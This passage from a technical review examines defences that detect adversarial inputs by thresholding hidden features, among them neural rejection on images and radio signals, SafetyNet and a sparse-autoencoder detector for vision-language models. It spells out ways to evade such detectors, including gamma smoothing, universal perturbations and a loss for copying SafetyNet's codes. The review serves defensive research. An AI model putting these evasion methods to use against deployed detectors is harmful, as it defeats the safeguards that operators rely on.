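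The preprint's formula could lead a reader to apply this backwards. It gives the kernel as exp(−‖z − z_i‖²/γ), in which a smaller γ would make the score flatter at a distance. But according to its text, larger values of γ produce more complex regions and smaller gradients, which is true only when γ multiplies the squared distance, as it does in the formula in Sotgiu's thesis. The values that cross-validation selected also make sense only as multipliers, because dividing by γ = 0.001 would shrink a support vector's influence to almost nothing at a distance of 0.1.

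Smoothing corrects the gradient's direction as well as its size. The direction matters because the fixed-step attack in Sotgiu's comparison rescales every gradient to a standard length. This makes up for a small gradient, unless it has been rounded to zero, but cannot correct one that points the wrong way.

Suppose that the true class has a support vector at (0, 0) and a wrong class has one at (4, 0), both with weight 1, and that the image's features lie at (0, 1.5). The wrong class's score rises as the features move away from the first point or towards the second. With γ = 1, the second point contributes about three million times less to the gradient than the first. The gradient therefore points straight up, away from the true class but not towards the wrong one, and an attacker who follows it ends up in a region with no support vectors. With γ = 0.05, the gradient is about (0.16, 0.07),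 which points mostly towards the wrong class.

Too much smoothing would remove this benefit. As γ approaches zero, the gradient of an SVM's score points in nearly the same direction everywhere, because the positive and negative weights balance. The copy then acts like a linear SVM, which has no accepted regions for the attacker to aim at. An attacker would probably have to try several values of γ. Crecchi and colleagues did not report which value they used or how much the smoothing lowered DNR's robust accuracy. Sotgiu's later description of the attack includes the doubled steps but not the smoothing.

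### Consequences for the earlier DNR results

The flat regions raise DNR's measured robustness even where they only prevent the search from finding adversarial examples that exist. On CIFAR-10, the gap between DNR's two results means that, for at least 42% of the images, the attack with fixed steps missed an adversarial example within the budget.

DNR's smaller lead over its fast version, 8 or 9 points with doubled steps, may arise because the learned centres are weaker or because they give the attack better gradients. One could test this by giving DNR the images that fooled fast DNR. If DNR accepted most of them with a wrong label, its extra robustness would come from the attack failing to find such images. Crecchi and colleagues did not report this test, but the later re-evaluation that cut DNR to 3% supports the second explanation.

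### Deep-RBF networks

FADER leaves the deep network unchanged and trains only the detectors. In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018), Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra instead trained an RBF output layer and the features together. RBF output layers go back to LeNet-5, a network for reading characters that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998. Later networks used softmax, partly because training LeNet-5 required several tricks to keep its gradients from vanishing.

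Habib Zadeh and colleagues avoided the problem by removing LeNet-5's saturating units, whose output barely changes once their input is large, and by training with a different loss. As in LeNet-5, the network outputs a distance for each class, but in a more general form:

d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀf(x) + b_k‖

Here f(x) is the feature vector, and A_k and b_k are a matrix and a vector that the network learns for class k. The norm is either the sum of the absolute values or the sum of the squares. The network chooses the class with the smallest distance and rejects the input if that distance exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the distance to the correct class and increases any other distance that is below a margin λ. Unlike the RBF score of an SVM, a distance does not flatten out far from the data, so it gives an attacker a usable gradient towards any class, as the LOTS loss does.

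On MNIST, the best version labelled 99.2% of test images correctly without rejection, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network with the same feature layers. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then set the threshold so that accuracy on clean images fell to 98% or 95%, and attacked the first 100 test images, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other digits.

A single-step gradient attack succeeded on an average of 1.80 of the nine targets against the ordinary network. Against the deep-RBF network, it succeeded on 0.79 at the looser threshold and 0.36 at the stricter one. A repeated-step attack instead succeeded more often against the deep-RBF network, on 3.93 targets at the looser threshold, compared with 1.03 against the ordinary network. Adding random noise to the training images reduced the deep-RBF figure to 0.76 at the looser threshold and 0.03 at the stricter one.

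These low rates are weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker. The attacks used the default settings of a software package, and the repeated attack was probably not working well, since it did worse than a single-step attack against an ordinary network. A stronger method, L-BFGS, often found adversarial examples for the deep-RBF network. These examples needed larger changes than those for the ordinary network, and Habib Zadeh and colleagues argued that some resembled the target digit. They tested only MNIST and left harder images such as CIFAR-10 to future work.

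## Neural rejection for radio signals

Researchers have also tested neural rejection on receivers that identify radio signals. A transmitter encodes information by varying the strength, frequency or phase of a radio wave, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. Decoding the signal requires knowing the modulation. Modulation classifiers infer it from the signal itself, which is useful for monitoring who is using a frequency band or for intercepting an enemy's messages. An attacker can fool such a classifier by transmitting a weak interfering signal, which adds to the original signal at the receiver.

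### How little power an attack needs

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked VT-CNN2, a convolutional network that recognises 11 modulations. They used RML2016.10a, a public dataset of 220,000 signals generated with GNU Radio. Each signal consists of 256 numbers, which give the wave's in-phase and quadrature components at 128 successive moments. The dataset covers 20 noise levels, and half of the signals are for training.

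Radio engineers compare powers in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means ten times the power, 0 dB means equal power and −10 dB means a tenth. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the signal with the background noise, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares the attacker's interference with the same noise. Sadeghi and Larsson considered a perturbation nearly imperceptible if its PNR was at most 0 dB, because it is then no stronger than the noise.

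With both ratios written as plain numbers, the ℓ2 budget for a received signal x is

ε = ‖x‖ · √(PNR / (SNR + 1))

The received signal contains signal and noise, so the noise makes up 1/(SNR + 1) of its power. Multiplying this fraction by PNR gives the attacker's share, and taking the square root converts power into length. At an SNR of 10 dB, ε is 30% of the received signal's length when PNR is 0 dB and 9.5% when it is −10 dB.

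Sadeghi and Larsson's attack on individual signals computes a gradient towards each wrong class, searches for the shortest step in that direction that changes the label, and uses the class that needs the shortest step. At a PNR of 0 dB, it made the network mislabel every signal at all three SNRs they plotted. But the attacker must know the network's weights, know the exact signal in advance, and transmit in sync with it.

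### One perturbation for every signal

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed change that makes a model change its label for most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it as a vector v that satisfies two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f(x) is the model's label for a randomly chosen input x, and δ is the share of inputs on which the attack is allowed to fail. On ImageNet photographs, they found perturbations that changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network, while altering each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255.

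An attacker can compute such a perturbation once and transmit it repeatedly, without decoding each signal first. Sadeghi and Larsson also removed the other two requirements by computing a universal perturbation on a substitute network and shifting it in time by a random amount. It worked almost as well as one that was computed on VT-CNN2 and correctly aligned.

Their method takes the normalised loss gradients of a few signals and finds their first principal component, the direction along which the gradients vary most. It then scales that direction to the permitted length. This perturbation halved the network's accuracy with a tenth of the signal's power. At an SNR of 10 dB, that equals the noise power, and the attack on individual signals had left no correct labels at that level.

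A universal perturbation is always a weaker test than the best attack on each input with the same budget. An attacker who optimises for each signal could choose the universal perturbation every time, so having other options can only lower the robust accuracy. Universal perturbations also tend to push inputs towards a few dominant labels, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with images. If one perturbation made a receiver label every signal as the same modulation, the signals that really had that modulation would still be labelled correctly, so accuracy with 11 equally common modulations would be 9% rather than zero.

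### Neural rejection against a universal perturbation

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) applied the basic scheme to this attack in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*. They posted the paper to arXiv in June 2025 but had presented it at GLOBECOM 2021, a communications conference (Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

They trained VT-CNN2 and took the features from its last hidden layer, two layers before the softmax output. They then trained a one-versus-all RBF SVM on these features, using three-fold cross-validation to choose C from 0.1, 1 and 10, and γ from 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. The system rejects a signal if no class score exceeds the threshold θ, which they write as S_0.

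The attacker knew the network, the SVM and the threshold. To compute the universal perturbation v, the attacker starts with v = 0 and a set of 50 training signals, and proceeds as follows:

1. Add v to a signal. If the system gives it a wrong label with a score above S_0, go on to the next signal.
2. Otherwise, look for the smallest further change that would produce such a label. For each wrong class t, compute the gradient of s_y − s_t, where y is the true class, and search along that direction for the shortest successful step. Keep the class that needs the shortest step.
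3. Add this change to v, and shrink v to length ε if it has become too long.
4. After going through all the signals, stop if the share that fools the system exceeds 1 − δ. Otherwise, go through them again.

The stopping rule does not limit the number of passes. If the budget is small, there may be no perturbation that reaches the target, and the procedure as written would then run forever. Zhang and colleagues did not report δ or say what they did in that case.

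They tested each perturbation on all 5,490 test signals with an SNR of 10 dB, and averaged the accuracy over ten perturbations, each computed from a new random set of 50 signals. The only baseline was the undefended network under its own white-box universal attack. Neural rejection was more accurate over a wide range of interference powers, and its advantage grew as the power increased. At a PNR of 0 dB, its accuracy was almost 20 percentage points higher.

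Random rejection probably cannot explain a gain this large. If the attack halved the undefended network's accuracy from about 75% to 37%, rejecting a random tenth of the signals would add only six points. The system may have rejected more than a tenth of clean signals, though, because Zhang and colleagues set S_0 to reject 10% of those it classified correctly, and misclassified signals tend to have lower scores. If it also rejected half of the misclassified signals, it would reject about 20% of all clean signals, and random rejection at that rate would add 13 points.

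More seriously, the attack may have been less effective against the defence than against the undefended network. The search in step 2 halves an interval of possible step lengths at each try, which is reliable only if a longer step works whenever a shorter one does. Rejection breaks this condition. Suppose that the maximum step length is 1, and that the system accepts a wrong label for steps between 0.2 and 0.4 but rejects the signal for longer ones. The search tries 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, all of which fail, and never finds the range that works. It then returns the maximum length of 1, although that step fails too, and the procedure may add this useless change to v.

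Each search also follows a single gradient, which can point the wrong way when the features are far from the SVM's training data. An undefended network has neither problem, so part of the 20-point gap may come from the search.

The study also did not use the strongest available attack. Its attack follows the procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which Sadeghi and Larsson had found less effective on these signals than their principal-component method. The attack also used fewer than five signals per modulation, and the image experiments suggest that more examples make a better perturbation. The study therefore gives some evidence that rejection helps against an attacker with one moderately good fixed perturbation, but it does not show how well rejection would work against a better one.

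### Label smoothing and noise training

In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, the same group (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) combined neural rejection with two changes to the network's training. They called this combination the first defence against adversarial examples for modulation classifiers. The paper first appeared as a journal letter in August 2021.

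Label smoothing makes the network less confident. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Smoothing replaces each target l with l − α(l − 1/N), where N is the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and 11 classes, the target for the true class falls to 0.909 and each of the others rises to 0.009. Training therefore no longer pushes the network's confidence towards 100%. Zhang and colleagues argued that overconfident networks are more sensitive to small changes.

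Gaussian noise training adds random noise, here with a variance of 0.003, to the training signals and keeps their labels. This encourages the network to give the same answer for slightly different versions of a signal. Both methods require retraining the network, so this defence lacks one of the main conveniences of neural rejection. After training the network, Zhang and colleagues trained the SVM on the features of 10,000 signals.

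They estimated the combined benefit with a simple formula. If the true class leads its closest competitor by a gap g, and the gradient of that gap with respect to the input is h, then changing every input value by at most ε can reduce the gap by about ε‖h‖₁, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of h. The attack therefore needs ε to exceed roughly g/‖h‖₁. This ratio averaged 0.00113 for ordinary neural rejection and 0.00167 with smoothing and noise, an increase of 48%. The estimate assumes that the scores change linearly and ignores the rejection threshold. A defence can also increase the ratio by making gradients small, without removing any adversarial examples.

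In the attack experiments, neural rejection did better than the undefended network, and adding label smoothing and noise training improved it further. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two additions separately, so we do not know how much each contributed.

### Results by modulation

The letter describes a military scenario in which the attacker is the transmitter, someone who wants to hide a signal's modulation from an eavesdropper. They add the perturbation before sending the signal, so they know the signal exactly and can align the perturbation with it. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the eavesdropper's network, SVM and threshold, perhaps from separate intelligence. The researchers optimised the attack for each signal because this attacker doesn't need a universal perturbation.

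For each wrong class, the attacker took one step of length ε along the gradient of the SVM scores, and stopped once the system accepted a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues again set the threshold to reject 10% of correctly classified clean signals, and scored rejections as in the iCub study. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over ten training runs, for the nine modulations the system classified correctly more than 40% of the time without an attack. "Defended" means neural rejection with both additions.

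| Modulation | Undefended, −10 dB | Defended, −10 dB | Undefended, 0 dB | Defended, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| AM-DSB | 61.0% | 85.9% | 21.0% | 61.3% |
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| CPFSK | 65.7% | 97.8% | 1.6% | 34.5% |
| GFSK | 74.5% | 89.5% | 1.3% | 36.3% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| QAM64 | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
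| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The average over the nine modulations rises from 43% to 74% at a PNR of −10 dB, and from 7% to 32% at 0 dB. The change varies widely by modulation. At −10 dB, AM-SSB gains 82 points, BPSK gains one and PAM4 loses three.

At 0 dB, the defence did worse than random rejection on BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK, which encode data in two, four and eight phases of the wave. It scored 7%, 2% and 6%, while an undefended network that rejected a random tenth of its inputs would score about 10% on each. The defence must therefore have accepted nearly all of the attacked signals with wrong labels, possibly because these modulations are so similar that a small change can give one the features of another.

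These low figures come from an attack with only one gradient step, so a better attack could reduce them further. The attack also seems to have been weak in places, since it left the undefended network with 37% accuracy on PAM4 and 21% on AM-DSB at 0 dB, where Sadeghi and Larsson had reported no correct labels. They tried several step lengths, while this attack used only the longest, which can overshoot the region of the wrong class. The high scores at −10 dB, such as 98.5% for AM-SSB, are therefore weak evidence that few adversarial examples existed within the budget.

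As in the iCub study, the attack also changed signals that the system had already mislabelled, which can turn errors into rejections. The system mislabels about a quarter of the signals at this noise level without an attack, so these rejections could noticeably raise the measured accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation for why rejection works here. They measured the cosine distance between the clean and attacked versions of a signal at each layer, and found that it grew much more than it did with random noise of the same power, especially at the last layer. They described this as neuron outputs growing larger, but cosine distance ignores vector size, so it cannot show this. They also concluded that the last layer was a good place to detect attacks, whereas Sotgiu and colleagues had argued almost the opposite when they added earlier layers to neural rejection. A large distance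 from the clean signal does not show which view is right, because the features could have moved either into a blind spot or in among the training data of another class.

### Adversarial training in place of noise

The group later replaced the random noise with attacked training signals. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because it rarely pushes a signal in a harmful direction. The letter reports good results for both versions of neural rejection against jamming with random noise, but for the same reason, these results are little evidence of how well either version resists a deliberate attack.

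In *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024), Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network learns to give attacked inputs their correct labels. They increased each training signal's perturbation budget only until the attack succeeded, so that signals near a class boundary did not distort the boundary too much. They smoothed the labels more for signals with larger budgets. They then replaced the output layer with an RBF SVM that had γ = 0.01 and a rejection threshold.

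The attacker again knew the network and the SVM, and optimised each perturbation with PGD in the ℓ2 norm. The attack minimised the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and used the rejection threshold only to determine when it had succeeded. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −10 dB, the new defence was about 12 percentage points more accurate than neural rejection with label smoothing and noise. Without the SVM, and therefore without rejection, the adversarially trained network was 17 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with smoothing and noise.

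This was a stronger test than the single-step attack in the letter, but it used standard PGD, which had greatly overstated the robustness of deep neural rejection in Sotgiu's image experiments. Zhang and colleagues did not report comparing search methods or checking that accuracy fell to zero with a large enough budget.

Zhang and colleagues attacked a rival defence more carefully than their own. It combined adversarial training with an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its input, and rejected signals that the autoencoder reproduced badly. Its developers had tested it against an attacker who ignored the autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that first changes the classifier's label and then, if the autoencoder still flags the signal, follows a gradient to reduce the reproduction error. Against this attack, the detector's accuracy was 10%. The detector also rejected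 10% of clean signals, so if the accuracy figure is the share of attacks it caught, it did no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues did not use a similar two-stage attack on their own defence, which would have raised a rejected signal's highest wrong score towards the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also claimed that their defence did not reduce accuracy on clean signals. They reported 74.5% accuracy for the undefended network, 75.5% for their network without rejection and 78.7% with rejection. The last figure probably covers only accepted signals, since rejecting a tenth of the inputs should otherwise lower accuracy. If so, the system correctly labelled about 71% of all clean signals, fewer than the undefended network.

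### Noise, distance and the attacker's aim

All three studies tested the defence only at an SNR of 10 dB, and the two that describe in detail how they set the threshold used signals at that SNR to do so. A receiver in use picks up signals of many strengths. Weaker signals may produce lower scores, so a threshold that rejects 10% of clean signals at 10 dB could reject far more at 0 dB.

The tests also favored the attacker by adding the perturbation directly to the received signal, as Sadeghi and Larsson had done. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) points out that this leaves out the channel, meaning whatever happens to a transmission on its way to the receiver. Reflections and fading can change the perturbation before it arrives. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) found that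 attackers need to account for the channel when designing a perturbation, and developed attacks for those who know it only partly. A distant attacker may therefore do worse than the attacker in the neural rejection experiments.

It is also debatable whether a rejection should count as a success for the receiver. In the military scenario, the transmitter wants to keep the eavesdropper from identifying the modulation, and a rejection does this as well as a wrong label. The eavesdropper still can't read the message, but does learn that the signal may be adversarial and can avoid wasting effort decoding it, which is the benefit Zhang and colleagues claimed. None of the three studies separates rejected signals from correctly labelled ones in its accuracy under attack, so their results do not show how often the receiver could still identify the modulation.

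## Other detectors that threshold hidden features

Neural rejection trains only on clean data, and its score depends on how close an input's deep features are to the training data of some class. Other detectors also use a threshold but change the score, the training data, or both. SafetyNet turns the features into discrete codes and trains on both clean and attacked images. Contrastive auxiliary networks reshape the features before a detector scores them, and a recent detector for vision-language models counts attack-related features.

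### SafetyNet's discrete codes

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) proposed that adversarial examples produce patterns in a network's late layers that clean images do not. It left the classifier unchanged and added an RBF SVM to detect adversarial images. The system rejects any image the SVM flags and returns the classifier's label for the rest.

The SVM receives a code instead of the raw activations. The binary version replaces each activation with 1 if it exceeds a fixed cutoff and 0 otherwise. A finer version uses several cutoffs to give each unit one of four values. With a single cutoff of 0.5, activations of 0.1, 0.6 and 3.0 become the code 0, 1, 1. Raising the second activation to 5 doesn't change the code, but raising the first to 0.55 changes it to 1, 1, 1.

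For binary codes, the squared distance between two codes is the number of units, h, on which they differ. A support vector's influence is therefore exp(−h/2σ²), where σ is the kernel's width and 1/(2σ²) corresponds to γ. With σ = 1, a support vector keeps 37% of its influence on a code that differs in two units, but only 0.005% on one that differs in twenty.

Neural rejection trains an SVM for each class, whereas SafetyNet's SVM only separates clean codes from attacked ones, without checking that the code matches the predicted label. If an altered picture of a dog produces the code of an ordinary cat, the classifier will label it a cat and the detector will accept it as clean.

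SafetyNet's coding also loses the bounded accepted region that an RBF SVM can have on raw features. A unit coded 1 can take any value above the cutoff without changing the score, so the accepted region extends without limit in that direction. SafetyNet has to learn from attacked training images which codes to reject.

### Attacks and fakes missing from training

Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with four attacks. They compared it with a detection subnetwork, a small neural network that Metzen and colleagues had trained on a classifier's hidden activations. The two detectors did about equally well when they were trained and tested on the same attack. On CIFAR-10, when they were trained on one attack and tested on the others, SafetyNet lost less accuracy. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coding, which removes details that might be specific to one attack.

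SafetyNet had more difficulty detecting DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a similar class is often nearby, and moving an image into it may not produce an unusual code. SafetyNet detected the attack more easily when the attack had to push the true class out of the network's top five labels. Bendale and Boult had predicted that OpenMax would have the same difficulty with similar classes, such as two kinds of shark.

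These results appear only as plots, but Lu and colleagues gave percentages for SceneProof, an application that checks whether a colour image and a depth map show the same real scene. The depth map records the distance to each point, and an attacker alters it to make a fake pass as real. Against attacks of the kind used in training, a detector on the penultimate layer flagged 89% of attacked fakes and 81% of attacked real scenes. It also flagged 17% of unaltered fakes and 12% of unaltered real scenes, so its false rejection rate was somewhat higher than the 10% used in most tests of neural rejection.

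Detection was less reliable on kinds of fake that were missing from training. When the depth map contained only zeros, the classifier accepted 23.5% of the images as real, and a pair of SafetyNet detectors rejected 82% of those, so 4.2% of all the images passed. For scenes from the Middlebury stereo collection, the classifier accepted 76% and the detectors rejected fewer than half of those, so about 40% passed. On average over five such kinds of fake, 17.3% passed. Lu and colleagues called these inputs attacks by an unfamiliar adversary, but nobody had optimised them against the network. They test how the system handles unfamiliar inputs, which is easier than handling deliberate evasion.

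### Whether the codes hide the weakness

A code changes only when an activation crosses a cutoff, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A narrow RBF kernel flattens the score further. Lu and colleagues openly relied on this, describing the design as a form of "gradient obfuscation" that was robust in their experiments.

Lu and colleagues also tried to evade the detector with a defence-aware attack, which replaces each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve and increases σ to widen the kernel. Increasing σ has the same effect as reducing γ, which Crecchi and colleagues did three years later when they used gamma smoothing on deep neural rejection. Most of the defence-aware attacks still failed. Lu and colleagues thought this was because the smoother copy, though easier to search, was too different from the real detector.

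The table gives the share of fake scenes that each system accepted as real. The three-layer version of SafetyNet rejects an image if any of its three SVMs flags it.

| Attack | No detector | Detection subnetwork | SafetyNet, one layer | SafetyNet, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.3% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| gradient attack on the classifier | 32.8% | 13.4% | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| gradient attack on classifier and detector | 32.8% | 26.3% | 16.3% | 13.2% |
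| images transferred from a retrained VGG19 | 20.0% | 17.1% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| images transferred from a retrained ResNet | 15.6% | 8.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

SafetyNet clearly resisted the gradient attack better than the subnetwork did. But the attack was weak. Even though the attacker had full access to the network, only a third of the fakes got past a classifier with no detector. This may be partly because the attack could change only the depth map.

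The attack transferred from a retrained VGG19 outperformed the full-access attack by one point against single-layer SafetyNet and by four points against the three-layer version. An attacker with full access can also build a substitute network, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any black-box attack with the same budget. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the codes mainly stopped the white-box search from finding adversarial examples that exist.

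An attacker could also bypass the SVM with an input that has the same code as a clean image with the desired label. Lu and colleagues sketched an argument that finding such an input is an intractable optimisation problem. They showed that a network can contain a unit that is active only in separate regions of the input space, for instance when one input value is close to 0 or close to 1. The set of inputs that produce a given code can therefore consist of disconnected pieces.

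This conclusion is too strong. The argument shows that the problem need not be convex, so a search can get stuck before reaching the best solution. Finding an ordinary adversarial example for a deep network is also a non-convex problem, but PGD usually succeeds. The attacker also needs only one piece of the set, as long as it is close to the original image.

Copying a code also doesn't require differentiating the code. Let t be the cutoff, z_j the activation of unit j and c_j its bit in the target code. The attacker can minimise

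L = Σ max(0, t − z_j) + Σ max(0, z_j − t)

where the first sum covers units with c_j = 1 and the second covers units with c_j = 0. Every unit on the wrong side of the cutoff contributes a slope of constant size with respect to its activation, however far the code is from the SVM's training data. For units that are completely switched off, the attacker would use the value just before the activation function, which still has a gradient. Rozsa and colleagues had already fooled OpenMax almost every time by imitating continuous activations, and here any value on the correct side of the cutoff is enough. Matching most of the bits may also suffice, because the SVM accepts codes close to its clean examples.

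Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), using losses tailored to each one. SafetyNet resisted the searches that Lu and colleagues tried, but its coding gives little reason to think that evasive images are rare.

Forcing SafetyNet to reject real images was easier. Images transferred from the retrained VGG19 made single-layer SafetyNet reject 45.6% of real scenes that the classifier still labelled correctly, compared with 9.4% without an attack. Lu and colleagues argued that this rate matters only for unattacked images, but it would also matter to someone trying to prove that an altered but genuine picture was real.

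### Contrastive auxiliary networks

A 2025 design returns to training only on clean data and tries to improve the features. It freezes the classifier and attaches a small auxiliary network to each of several hidden layers. Each network projects its layer's activations onto a sphere and learns to classify clean images by their direction from the centre.

The training loss comes from ArcFace, a face-recognition method. Let β_k be the angle between an image's vector and the learned direction for class k. The score of a wrong class is proportional to cos(β_k), but the score of the true class y is proportional to cos(β_y + m), where m is a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, an image 30° from its own class's direction is scored as if it were 59° away. Training therefore keeps pulling the image towards that direction even after the network labels it correctly. This produces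 tight clusters with wide gaps between them, and an attack that shifts the features slightly is more likely to leave them in a gap.

The auxiliary networks supply features to a separate detector. One version uses deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which checks whether the closest training examples at each layer have the label the network predicts. Another uses DNR's SVMs on several layers.

A comparison with ordinary DNR used CIFAR-10, part of ImageNet and a collection of images of 45 kinds of mammal. It tested a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and a vision transformer on each data set. The attacks were the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks. The table gives the F-measure, which here measures how well a detector flags attacked images without also flagging clean ones. The values are percentages averaged over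 the nine combinations of data set and network, at an attack budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNR | 69.3 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Auxiliary networks with DkNN | 83.0 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| Auxiliary networks with DNR | 84.6 | 95.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

A detector that flags every image scores 66.7 when half of the images are attacked, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. DNR was within one point of that score in 19 of the 36 combinations of data, network and attack, and above 97 in nine others. It usually worked either almost perfectly or barely at all, depending mostly on the network, so the averages don't describe a typical case. The auxiliary networks helped most where DNR had failed, as with the vision transformers. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, DNR alone scored 99.4 against PGD, and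 adding the auxiliary networks lowered this to 96.4.

The comparison also used a separate threshold for each combination, chosen to maximize the F-measure. Finding that threshold requires attacked images, even though the detectors were trained without them, and a real defender would not know which attack to tune for. Choosing thresholds this way also lets the false rejection rate vary between detectors.

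The four attacks are standard ways of changing a classifier's label, so the table is little evidence of how well the detector would withstand an attacker who optimises against it. Such an attacker could aim for another class's cluster on the sphere, which would be a clear target if the cluster were tight.

### Counting attack-related features

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and write a reply. An adversarial image can make one describe something that isn't in the picture. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model.

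A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features in a large set. SAEgis uses one with 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at each position in the image. To find the features related to attacks, the designer runs 800 clean images and 100 attacked ones through the model. A feature's score for an image is its strongest activation multiplied by log(1 + n), where n is the number of positions at which it is active. SAEgis keeps the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to attacked images.

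For a new image, the detector counts how many of the 256 features are active at each position and averages the counts. It flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold, set at the 98th percentile of the averages for 100 other clean images to give an intended false rejection rate of 2%. SAEgis rejects images that resemble known attacks, so an attack that activates other features would pass. Neural rejection instead rejects images that resemble no known class.

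The paper claims that this procedure ensures a false rejection rate of at most 2%, but that holds only for the images used to set the threshold. With 100 of those images, only two lie above the threshold, and the true rate on new images of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. The best version of SAEgis averages the counts from three layers. The table gives its results against FOA-Attack, the newest of three attacks tested. The share of clean images flagged was recalculated from the published precision and recall. NIPS17 and LLaVA contain ordinary pictures.

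| Images for setting up the detector | Test images | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | 100% | 1% |
| LLaVA | LLaVA | 99% | 2% |
| medical | medical | 92% | 5% |
| NIPS17 | medical | 92% | 1% |
| LLaVA | medical | 93% | 2% |
| medical | NIPS17 | 100% | 22% |
| medical | LLaVA | 99% | 16% |

A detector set up on medical images still caught almost every attack on ordinary pictures, but it flagged clean ones about ten times as often as intended, probably because ordinary pictures activate more of the selected features even when clean. A simpler baseline, which compared hidden activations with the averages for clean and attacked images, did much worse. When transferred from medical images to LLaVA, it flagged every picture, clean or attacked.

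The paper does not test SAEgis against an attacker who knows about it. All three attacks optimise an image on other models and rely on that image also fooling the target. The count has no useful gradient, but the activations of the 256 features do, so an attacker with access to the detector could add them to the loss and reduce them while changing the model's reply. The paper suggests that the earliest layer detects fine textures left by attacks, so even an attacker without access might try smoother changes to the image.

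### Training on attacks or on clean data

Attacked training images help most when future attacks resemble them. SAEgis on a single late layer detected 95% of FOA-Attack images from NIPS17 when its features came from the same attack, but only 37% when they came from SSA-CWA, an older attack. With the SSA-CWA features, the earliest layer still detected 90% and the three-layer average 98%, so the choice of layers mattered more than having examples of the right attack.

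Clean data alone is also not always enough to build a detector. One of the radio defences thresholded an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but in the SAEgis experiments this error was almost the same for clean and attacked images. SAEgis needed attacked examples to find the features that did differ.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) uses CIFAR-100 to compare detectors trained with and without attacked images. The paper's detector, MACS, uses only clean data. It estimates the probability of each class from clusters of activations at many layers, then compares the resulting map with the typical map for the predicted class. The Deep Mahalanobis Detector measures how far activations lie from each class's training data and uses attacked images to learn how much weight to give each layer.

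On a VGG16, the rival detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 over four attacks when trained on the attack it was tested on, and 0.75 when trained on the other three. On a vision transformer, it had 0.86 and 0.84. MACS scored 0.85 on the VGG16 and 0.91 on the transformer without any attacked images. The measured drop on unseen attacks is probably an underestimate, because two of the four attacks, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), are very similar, and training on one helps the detector catch the other.

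Training the rival detector on the wrong examples hurt its performance far more when Capelli and colleagues tested it on detecting unfamiliar images instead of attacks. They trained it to separate CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers, then tested it on separating CIFAR-100 images from photographs of places. On the vision transformer, its AUROC was 0.99 when it had trained on places but 0.03 when it had trained on house numbers, which means it almost always ranked the two kinds of image in the wrong order.

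Another option is to attack the detector and retrain it on those attacks. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks*, a 2021 paper, applies this to SimCat, a detector that needs only a few attacked examples. After retraining with 25 examples per type of attack, SimCat had 71.7% robustness on ImageNet against an attack designed to evade it, with an ℓ2 budget of 2. Retraining addresses a weakness of both SafetyNet and SAEgis, whose training attacks target only the model. However, a stronger attack could still find images that the retraining didn't cover.

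### Detection at a fixed false rejection rate

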